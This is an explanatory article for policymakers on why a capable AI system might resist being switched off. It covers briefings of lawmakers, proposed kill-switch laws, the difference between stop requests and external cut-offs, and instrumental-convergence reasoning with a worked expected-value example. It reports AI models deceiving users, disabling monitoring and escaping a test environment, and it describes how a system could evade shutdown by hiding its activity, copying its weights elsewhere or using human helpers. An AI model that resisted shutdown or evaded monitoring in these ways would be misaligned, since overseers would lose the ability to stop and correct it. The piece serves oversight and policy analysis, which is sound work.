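# Explaining to policymakers why a capable AI system might resist being switched off

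## Briefers, officials and the question of switching AI off

When someone warns a government that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could become dangerous, an obvious reply is "Can't we just turn it off?" The question implies an off-switch assurance, the claim that people can switch off a dangerous AI system in time to stop it. Briefers, the campaigners, researchers, company employees and government scientists who explain AI risk to officials, often dispute this claim. They argue that a capable system working towards a goal may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can do nothing more for the goal once it is off. The officials who hear this argument are legislators, ministers, legislative staff and civil servants without technical training in AI, and few have time to check it themselves.

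The answer affects how much a government needs to do before a system goes into use. Ted Lieu, a US congressman who introduced a kill-switch bill in July 2026, compares AI with factories, subways and jet skis, which all have emergency stops, and with the food, toys and cars that American regulators recall when they prove unsafe. AI should not, in Lieu's words, be "the one machine we cannot turn off". A government that takes this view can let a product onto the market, watch it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to regulate toys, but if the withdrawal might not work, the checks have to come earlier, before release or even before training. In remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Greg Casar, another member of the House, describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off, and proposes to ban it.

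In October 2023, experts in the UK's Government Office for Science considered an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely", City AM's *No10* reported. They said it would require AI programs to "outpace mitigations" and to "be able to avoid being switched off". The following week Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Elon Musk agreed that runaway robots might call for physical "off-switches", according to Context's *Britain's AI Summit*. Much of the later argument concerns software that runs in data centres, often in many copies, rather than robots.

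### Who briefs officials, and why

The fullest published record of how briefings go comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international prohibition on superintelligent AI. It works with the UK Parliament and, according to Fortune (2026), in Germany, Canada and the United States. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, the House of Lords 35%, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. ControlAI asks the people it meets to sign a public statement on the risk of human extinction, and about a third of the first seventy or so did. The group has a stake in the shutdown question because an official who trusts that an off switch will work has much less reason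 to support a ban.

AI companies have more people to send. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many of them presumably worked on issues other than AI. Competition with China has been a favourite theme in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms have used it to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In Transformer's judgement, some of the people making this case believe it, and others want government contracts and a return on their investment.

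Company messages sometimes conflict, even when they come from the same person. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that by November 2026 Wang, then Meta's chief AI officer, was warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Some parliamentarians take such warnings for hype meant to attract investors. In an earlier account of the ControlAI briefings, García Martínez calls that a fair concern and replies that scientists and former employees with no stake in attracting investors have said the same.

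Research results often reach officials second-hand. In a House of Commons debate in December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one speaker said that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had found an OpenAI model trying to deceive users and disable monitoring. García Martínez also recommends Apollo's work to other briefers, along with a two-minute video and an article in *The Times*. Each retelling is shorter, and the conditions of a test are the easiest part to leave out. Academics sometimes speak to legislators directly. According to the campaign group PauseAI, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, told members of the European Parliament that eight out of ten top AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence to lead to a loss of control. An official should trace that figure to a survey before repeating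 it.

Research groups want officials and developers to use their findings. Some also have a commercial interest, since developers buy outside testing. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had outsiders examine its V4 Pro model for the ability to escape human control.

Governments also have their own briefers. In the UK, ministers are advised by the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives some $10 million, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute has no product to sell or campaign to win, but it answers to a government that also wants economic growth from AI, and it needs the companies' cooperation to examine their models.

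A background paper by Parliament's own staff at the House of Lords Library discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or can do so only at extreme cost. It follows the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 in distinguishing active pathways to loss of control from passive ones, in which people stop overseeing AI systems properly. An off switch is of little use if nobody is watching the system closely enough to know when to press it.

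### Forty-five minutes

A ControlAI briefing lasts about 45 minutes. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes offices with very little capacity to prepare for a briefing or follow it up. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the Lords have none.

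By the same account, 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for simple tasks, such as help with a speech, and their staff knew slightly more. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". People who know AI in this way have little reason to wonder whether it could resist a shutdown, because they have always been able to stop it by closing the browser window. Parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask what they called silly questions. Some held assumptions that emerged only late in the conversation. One parliamentarian, for example, was confident that a company's board would stop it from building something unacceptably dangerous.

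The 80–85% is a campaigner's impression from meetings, not a questionnaire result, and it covers only people who agreed to meet ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. American evidence from the same period is mixed. An advocate whom García Martínez quotes met a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works, and a district office director who wanted material explaining what a data centre is. Yet Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found lawmakers at a House committee hearing in mid-2025 far better informed about advanced AI than would have been thinkable months before. The figure probably went out of date quickly in Britain as well. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since July, though that can happen without officials learning much about how the technology works.

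The format also limits what a briefer can say. García Martínez advises against dense technical detail, because parliamentarians who cannot repeat a point in their own words will be reluctant to speak about it. She also says briefers should explain how AI systems work and why they might scheme before mentioning that some can. This leaves room for only a few ideas, each of which has to be short and correct.

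### Models, agents and goals

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers don't choose these numbers themselves but write a training program that sets them. The program starts with roughly random values, has the model predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error to reduce it. Further training rewards answers and completed tasks that people or automatic checks rate highly.

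ControlAI sums this up by saying that AI is "grown, not built". The phrase is fair on the main point, because although developers choose the data, the rewards and the tests, they cannot tell from the trained model's numbers what it will do in a new situation. García Martínez quotes a podcast in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that people understood perhaps 3% of how these systems work.

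García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems that resist shutdown have not been programmed to do so. Engineers also cannot write a line of code that guarantees a model will comply with a stop request, which is an instruction to shut down that the system itself can obey or ignore. Developers can only train the model towards compliance and then test whether the training worked. An external cut-off, in which people remove the system's computing power, electricity or access, does not depend on its cooperation. "Turn it off" can mean either, so an official who is assured that a system can be turned off should ask which is meant.

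An agent is a model that acts as well as answers. A surrounding program carries out the model's output as a command (open this file, run this code, send this message), feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. This loop can run for hours without a person reading each step. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer, an agent may do a lot before someone notices a problem. ControlAI describes this as a contrast between tools and agents, and in early 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, was already warning of agents that complete tasks "with only limited human instruction".

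In this debate, a system has a goal if it chooses actions by how well they serve some outcome. A route planner is a simple example, because if a road is closed, it finds another way to the same destination. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or awareness. The goal may come from a user's instruction or from tendencies that training happened to reward, and these two may differ.

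Suppose a ministry sets an agent to move its records to a new computer system by Friday. If someone shuts the agent down on Wednesday, the records will not be moved. A system that chooses actions by how well they help complete the transfer therefore has a reason to avoid the shutdown, just as it has a reason to avoid losing its network connection. This reason is instrumental, meaning that avoiding shutdown helps with another goal. A system with a survival drive would instead value its own continuation for its own sake.

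An agent may have an instrumental reason to stay on, such as needing to finish a transfer. That reason disappears if another program is ready to finish the transfer just as well, while a survival drive would remain. The term "shutdown resistance" covers behaviour that prevents, delays or evades a shutdown, whatever its cause. A misread instruction or a software fault can also produce it.

Some of the people García Martínez briefed assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. An official who assumes this, and who sensibly doubts that a computer program is either, will dismiss the argument that AI might resist being switched off. The House of Lords Library quotes a speech on national security that separates harm from intent for a general audience: AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but it would still be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

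### The official language of control in November 2026

National leaders have also spoken about human control of AI. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives China's account in English, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Thorbecke renders the phrase as "always under human control", the wording Xi had also used at the White House in September. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" and gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

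On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind one principle. As worded in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Burnham was drawing on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute said it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that AI does what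 people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Stepping in presumably includes switching a system off, though the Downing Street text does not specify who would do that, how, or how quickly.

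## What a promise that AI can be switched off assumes

"If it goes rogue, you can stop it," Brett Guthrie, a Republican member of the US House, told a technology conference on 8 October 2026. Guthrie was explaining why AI developers should have to maintain a kill switch. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Guthrie and Ted Lieu both presented the switch as a way to deal with dangerous systems without slowing AI development. Guthrie's sentence is an off-switch assurance, and in a real emergency it would be true only if five conditions held together:

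- Notice: someone realises that the system is dangerous while there is still time to act.
- Authority: someone has the right to order a shutdown and is willing to use it.
- Reach: the order takes effect on every running copy of the system.
- Bearable loss: people can manage without whatever the system was doing for them.
- Non-interference: the system does nothing to defeat the other four.

Nobody has measured how often each condition would hold. If, for illustration, each held in nine out of ten emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold together in about 59 out of 100 (0.9 to the fifth power). An official who hears that engineers can always cut the power learns something about reach but very little about the other four conditions.

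People can fail to notice a problem with an AI system even when the system does nothing to hide it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. Gottheimer's office argued in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most organisations have no reliable way to know how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, who built them or what they can access. Employees start some of these agents, and others arrive inside software from outside suppliers. The bill would direct a federal standards agency to write guidance on controlling them, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. AI developers presumably watch their own models more closely than an ordinary business can, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that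 the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and wants companies to monitor sophisticated models continuously and automatically.

It is difficult to reach every copy of a model because one model usually runs as many copies. A company stores the numbers that make up the model, called its weights, in files, and can load the same files onto many machines to serve many users at once. Ending one conversation leaves the others running. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), there is no red button that would stop every copy. Companies could turn off individual servers, but a very capable system runs across many.

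The instrumental argument, that a system working towards a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, applies most directly to non-interference. A system could interfere by, for example, avoiding detection or keeping a copy running elsewhere, so a failure of non-interference can also cause a failure of notice or reach. The argument has less to do with authority and loss, although a capable system could in principle weaken both by persuading people that it is harmless or that they need it.

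A company can rehearse a shutdown to find out how long it takes, whether staff have the authority to act, and whether their order reaches every machine. But a rehearsal with a system that does nothing to interfere is weak evidence that the company could shut down one that does.

### Stop requests and external cut-offs

An agent that receives the message "shut down now" and keeps working has refused a stop request. An engineer can still end the program from another machine, revoke the passwords and permissions the agent depends on, or cut the electricity. The refusal is evidence of how the agent behaves, but it doesn't remove any of these options.

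A stop request can be a program rather than a message. Suppose the shutdown command is a small program on the same computer as the agent, and the agent has permission to edit files there. The command then works only if the agent leaves it alone, so it is a stop request in the terms used here, though engineers might well call it a kill switch. An external cut-off has to act from somewhere the system cannot reach. An official who is shown a kill switch can therefore ask what the system has permission to change.

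Critics of kill-switch laws sometimes blur the distinction between sending an AI a shutdown command and physically disconnecting it as much as supporters do. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a 2026 op-ed in the Washington Examiner, opens with an imagined rogue AI that is attacking air traffic control and the electricity grid. The AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. New passwords might block commands sent over the network, but they would not stop a technician from disconnecting the servers.

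A system would need more than a tendency to refuse to defeat every kind of external cut-off. It might hide what it was doing, so that nobody tried to cut it off until the damage was done. It might have copies on machines that its operators did not know about or had no right to enter. That would take access to the weights, which companies guard, and enough suitable hardware to run them. It might also have human helpers who kept it running because they profited from it, believed in it or did not understand what they were helping with. Each of these capabilities needs its own evidence, so showing that a model ignored a shutdown instruction does not show that nobody could turn it off.

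An external cut-off works on a chatbot today, but that does not show that it will always work. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. An assurance that the cut-off will work on much more capable systems is therefore a forecast, as is a warning that it would fail.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The bill would make part of the promise that AI can be switched off a legal duty. Brendan Steinhauser, a supporter of the bill who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

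The duties would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' earnings. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A threshold based on cost can miss a dangerous system built cheaply, which is perhaps why the bill has the secretary of homeland security update the definitions every year. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

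Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the secretary must consider a graduated scheme, in which milder steps could come before a full shutdown when there is evidence of a credible risk. These steps include slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

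Emergency orders have a higher bar. The secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred, and the response must be proportionate to it. The company carries out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency notes that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request does not suspend the order. It can later go to a federal appeals court.

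Breaking the general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and breaking the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher maximum, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalties are for failing to maintain the switch, report an incident or obey an order. The bill does not make developers legally responsible for harms that their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle has described it that way.

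A covered incident can take four forms. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that alters its own safety restrictions and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

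The sabotage trigger comes closest to the instrumental argument, but a shutdown order works only if the company can still cut the model off. Suppose a model deletes the small program that was meant to end its session, and the company notices. The secretary orders a shutdown, and engineers stop the servers from outside. The law works in this case because the external cut-off still works. Now suppose that copies of the model are also running on machines the company does not control, so the external cut-off has failed too. The same trigger applies, but the secretary can only order the company to do what it has already tried to do. A fine of $20 million a day may move a reluctant company, but it has no effect on the model.

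The bill requires a "technical capability" to shut down but does not require that the capability work against a system that interferes with it. CISA could add such a requirement in its rules, or recommend one in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days. As introduced, the bill does most to secure authority and improves reach within a company's own machines, but it largely assumes that the system will not interfere.

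Timing matters a great deal for two of the other triggers. The government can respond to concealment only after the concealment has at least partly failed. But a system that has gained access to its own weights may not yet have a copy running elsewhere, and if the company notices at that point, an external cut-off can still reach the whole system.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing". There is a good reason for this, since companies might otherwise avoid the tests most likely to expose dangerous behaviour. But the sponsors present the bill in their press release as addressing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anadolu Agency concludes that the incident would not necessarily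 have triggered the law. Lawyers could argue either way, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which an escaped model has left, but leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The exclusion applies to the government's emergency power and the company's duty to report incidents, but not to the duty to maintain a shutdown capability.

### Who would press it

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it to the companies. FOX 13 Seattle quotes Kennedy as saying, "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch". On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which one objection can stop, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Anews' *US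 Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. Eight days later, Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill of the same name.

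In many emergencies the two approaches would have the same result, because a company that sees its model doing serious damage will usually want to stop it. They differ when the company hesitates. Its engineers probably know the most about what is happening, but the company would lose revenue from a shutdown and may think the danger is exaggerated. Lieu and Moran's bill lets the government overrule the company, while Kennedy's keeps officials from shutting down a model for bad reasons but relies on the company's judgement.

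A British proposal goes further than either. In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed it. The amendment would allow regulations that give the secretary of state power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of the AI systems in it, in an emergency. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

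NC12 deals with several practical matters that the American bill leaves open. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep secure channels open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming operations. If an operator seemed likely to break these rules, the regulations could let ministers themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. Operators facing such action could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. The secretary of state would report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

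The exercises would test authority and reach, and the power to enter a building does not depend on a model's cooperation. But the amendment covers only AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. A model that a developer is still testing internally would seem to fall outside it, much as incidents during testing fall outside the American bill. A British minister also has no power to close a data centre abroad.

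In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline quotes an argument that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligences created in the United States. This is a fair objection, since no national switch can stop a dangerous system that runs in another country. It is weaker against a switch for AI systems in Britain's own data centres, where a shutdown order could take effect. The rejection makes Burnham's November principle, that humans must always retain control, harder to turn into a procedure.

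European Union law already provides for human intervention in AI systems, though for a different purpose. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use and stop them safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to the tendency to trust its output too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles concern whether people within the organisation using a system, such as an employer screening job applicants, can notice problems and have the authority to act. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so Article 14 does not by itself require a developer to be able to stop every copy of a general-purpose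 model.

Governments can also ask for an off switch when they buy AI. MeriTalk reports that on 23 September 2026 Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered the state to develop safeguards for buying AI, including independent safety reviews and, for certain systems, consideration of a kill switch. A purchasing contract can cover only the systems the state uses, but it doesn't need a vote in Congress.

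### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government had forced a company to withdraw advanced models before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic brought the models back.

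In this case, the problem was noticed early because outside researchers found it and the government learned of it. The order reached the users it was meant for, but also a great many others. Customers lost the two models for less than three weeks, and most presumably had older models to go back to, since these were the newest. A company that had run its operations on Fable 5 for several years might have struggled with even that short an interruption.

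The weak part was the legal authority, because Commerce used export-control law, which Congress did not write for this purpose. In a Lawfare article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein argues that the episode showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Lieu's office similarly says that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly".

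The withdrawal is very weak evidence about shutdown resistance. The danger was that people would misuse the models, and nothing in the accounts suggests that either model tried to stay available. Withdrawing a model from customers is also different from switching it off, since a developer can keep running it internally. The AI Kill Switch Act reflects this difference by listing the ability to cut off users' access separately from the ability to shut the system down. A briefer can cite the June 2026 withdrawal to show that a government and a cooperative company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but citing it as proof that people can stop a system that interferes with shutdown would overstate the evidence.

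### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI has published the most specific figure for shutdown speed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that a central system can stop the model output of a job (a piece of work run on a company's computers, such as a training run) within 35 seconds of a halt order. This appears to be an external cut-off.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. Before that, someone has to notice a problem, understand it and find a person willing to stop an expensive job, which could take minutes or weeks. An agent can also carry out many commands in 35 seconds, which would matter if it were in the middle of an attack. For most other purposes, the time needed to notice the problem will matter far more than the 35 seconds.

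A central system can stop only the jobs it controls, so a halt order would not affect a copy running on someone else's machines. OpenAI also reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that its strongest models continually test the containment. Both measures make it less likely that a copy will escape, and the testing partly checks whether the halt system's assumptions hold against a capable opponent. An official could ask how the company arrived at the figure, whether it covers models in use by customers as well as those in training, and whether the company has tried an unannounced halt on a model told to avoid one.

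The losses from a shutdown are also easier to accept in a laboratory. A developer that stops a training run loses time and money. If it stops a model that thousands of organisations rely on, those organisations lose time and money too, and they will complain.

### Objections to a kill-switch law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that requiring a switch could make companies less careful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and go no further, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Thierer also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and more likely that it would use the law wrongly.

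The objection is strongest where the bill lacks detail. A company could pass an inspection by shutting down a model that does not interfere, and an official could take the certificate as a general assurance. Thierer's alternative depends on customers rewarding safety, but they have little way to judge a shutdown system they never see in use. Darren Guccione, who heads the company Keeper Security, takes a middle position in ITPro's report, saying that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself but would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet.

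Lieu's public replies mostly address a different complaint, that the bill would slow innovation. In a CNBC interview that Lieu's office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said that the bill does not slow down how companies build their models, and compared it to crash testing for cars. A recall is a closer parallel, because manufacturers crash-test a car before they sell it, whereas the bill would require no safety test of a model before release. Another supporter, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, argues in the sponsors' press release that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will deploy them faster and win more customers. If that is right, some companies will build a good switch without a law, but officials would still have to find out which ones had.

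Other critics worry about who would decide to use the switch. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would make that decision, what the switch would shut off and when using it would be justified. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary decides, must keep the response proportionate and must report to Congress. Much else would wait for CISA's rules, and the bill's phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe anything from a catastrophe to an ordinary software fault. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a failed American plan of the 1990s for encryption chips whose keys the government could obtain. It warns that mandatory kill switches for agents would endanger critical infrastructure.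 The sponsors can answer that their bill gives the government no key, since each company keeps control of its own switch. Even so, a mechanism that can stop a widely used model at once would be an attractive target, and companies would have to protect it.

Charlotte Wilson, of the security company Check Point, told ITPro that AI is on phones and laptops, across networks and in data centres, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." This is true of AI in general, but it exaggerates the difficulty of stopping a single model that runs only on its developer's servers. It applies fully to open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines, so no one can guarantee that every copy can be switched off, whether or not the system resists. In the CNBC interview, Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem", said that the bill as written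 would not affect them, and left open whether to bring them into an alert system later.

People's dependence on a model could undermine the promise that it can be switched off, even if every copy sat in one building. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, warns in the same ITPro report that work built around a model could stop overnight if the model suddenly became unavailable, and that a switch used too readily or without clear standards could itself do economic harm. ITPro adds that smaller firms are more likely to rely on a single model. The sponsors address this with the graduated scheme, in which the government can slow a model or disable one capability before ordering a full shutdown, and services can move to a backup or an earlier version. That helps only if the backup exists and people have practised using it, and it may fail if the earlier version has the same fault. An official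 responsible for a hospital or a benefits office can check now whether it could cope with a shutdown by asking staff to work for a day without the system.

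## Why pursuing a goal can give a system a reason to avoid shutdown

The argument that an AI system might interfere with its own shutdown goes back at least to the AI researcher Omohundro (2008), who argues that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off". The robot can't play chess when it is off, so if it chooses its actions to play good chess, it has a reason to stay on.

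In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point. He argued that some things would raise a system's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). His examples include staying in operation, keeping the same goals and gaining resources. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would have instrumental reasons to do some of the same things.

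Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The system chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal.
2. A shutdown would lower the chance of reaching that goal.
3. The system can foresee this.
4. The system can affect whether the shutdown happens.
5. Nothing that the system weighs more heavily favours letting the shutdown go ahead.

If all five conditions hold, the system will act to avoid the shutdown, even if it has no feelings. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) suggests that readers who object to saying a machine "wants" something can read "wants" as "acts as if it wants."

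For many capable systems, at least one of the premises is false. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no information about the people who could turn it off and no means of stopping them. It therefore poses no shutdown problem, even though it can play chess extremely well. But an agent that can read email, run commands and send messages may come across a plan to shut it down, and may have permissions that let it interfere.

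The argument assumes that a system chooses actions by their effect on a goal, which is true of systems to varying degrees. Omohundro expects it of self-improving systems because inconsistent preferences waste resources. In a talk based on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. That person would drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro argues that a system able to improve itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economics textbooks, which gives every outcome a score and pursues the highest expected score. This prediction is about self-improving machines, and present-day agents may fit it only loosely. The argument about shutdown applies better to systems that more reliably find new routes to the same outcome when circumstances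 change.

### A worked example

Suppose again that an agent has to move a ministry's records to a new computer system by Friday. It succeeds 90% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that someone shuts it down first, in which case it fails. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it has a 70% chance of running until Friday, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If it blocks the switch, and blocking always works and carries no penalty, its expected score is 0.90, which is 0.27 higher.

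Now suppose the agent also gives some weight to compliance and adds that weight to its score whenever it leaves the switch alone. With a weight of 0.20, leaving the switch alone scores 0.83, which is less than the 0.90 for blocking, so the agent still blocks. With a weight of 0.30, it scores 0.93, and the agent leaves the switch alone. The agent blocks if the weight is below 0.27 and complies if it is above. Two agents that are equally capable, have the same task and understand the switch equally well can therefore act differently because of the last premise, about compliance. If the agent gives compliance no weight, even a 1% chance of shutdown is enough reason to block, since leaving the switch alone then scores 0.891.

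The other premises affect how much weight the agent needs to give compliance:

| Change to the example | Score for leaving the switch alone | Score for blocking it | Weight on compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Blocking works only half the time | 0.63 | 0.765 | 0.135 |
| Blocking takes time and cuts the chance of success to 60% | 0.63 | 0.60 | None |
| After a shutdown, another program would finish the transfer 80% of the time | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
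| Shutdown is certain unless the agent blocks it | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A ministry can make some of these changes without knowing what factors the agent weighs. It can keep a second program ready to take over and restrict the agent's permissions so that interfering with a shutdown is slow or unlikely to work.

The bottom row is more worrying. An agent with a weight of 0.50 on compliance leaves the switch alone on Monday, when a shutdown is only a possibility. If an engineer decides on Wednesday to use the switch and the agent finds out, 0.50 is no longer enough to keep it from interfering. Higher stakes also raise the weight needed. In the original example, the agent would need a weight of 2.7 if it counted success as 10 instead of 1. An agent could therefore pass a test with a small task and an unlikely shutdown but still resist being switched off in an emergency.

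Developers could try to avoid the trade-off by training the agent to treat compliance as a fixed rule, so it never considers blocking the switch, whatever the stakes. This would make the last premise false only if the training worked and the agent recognised every action that amounts to blocking the switch.

### Thornley's theorem

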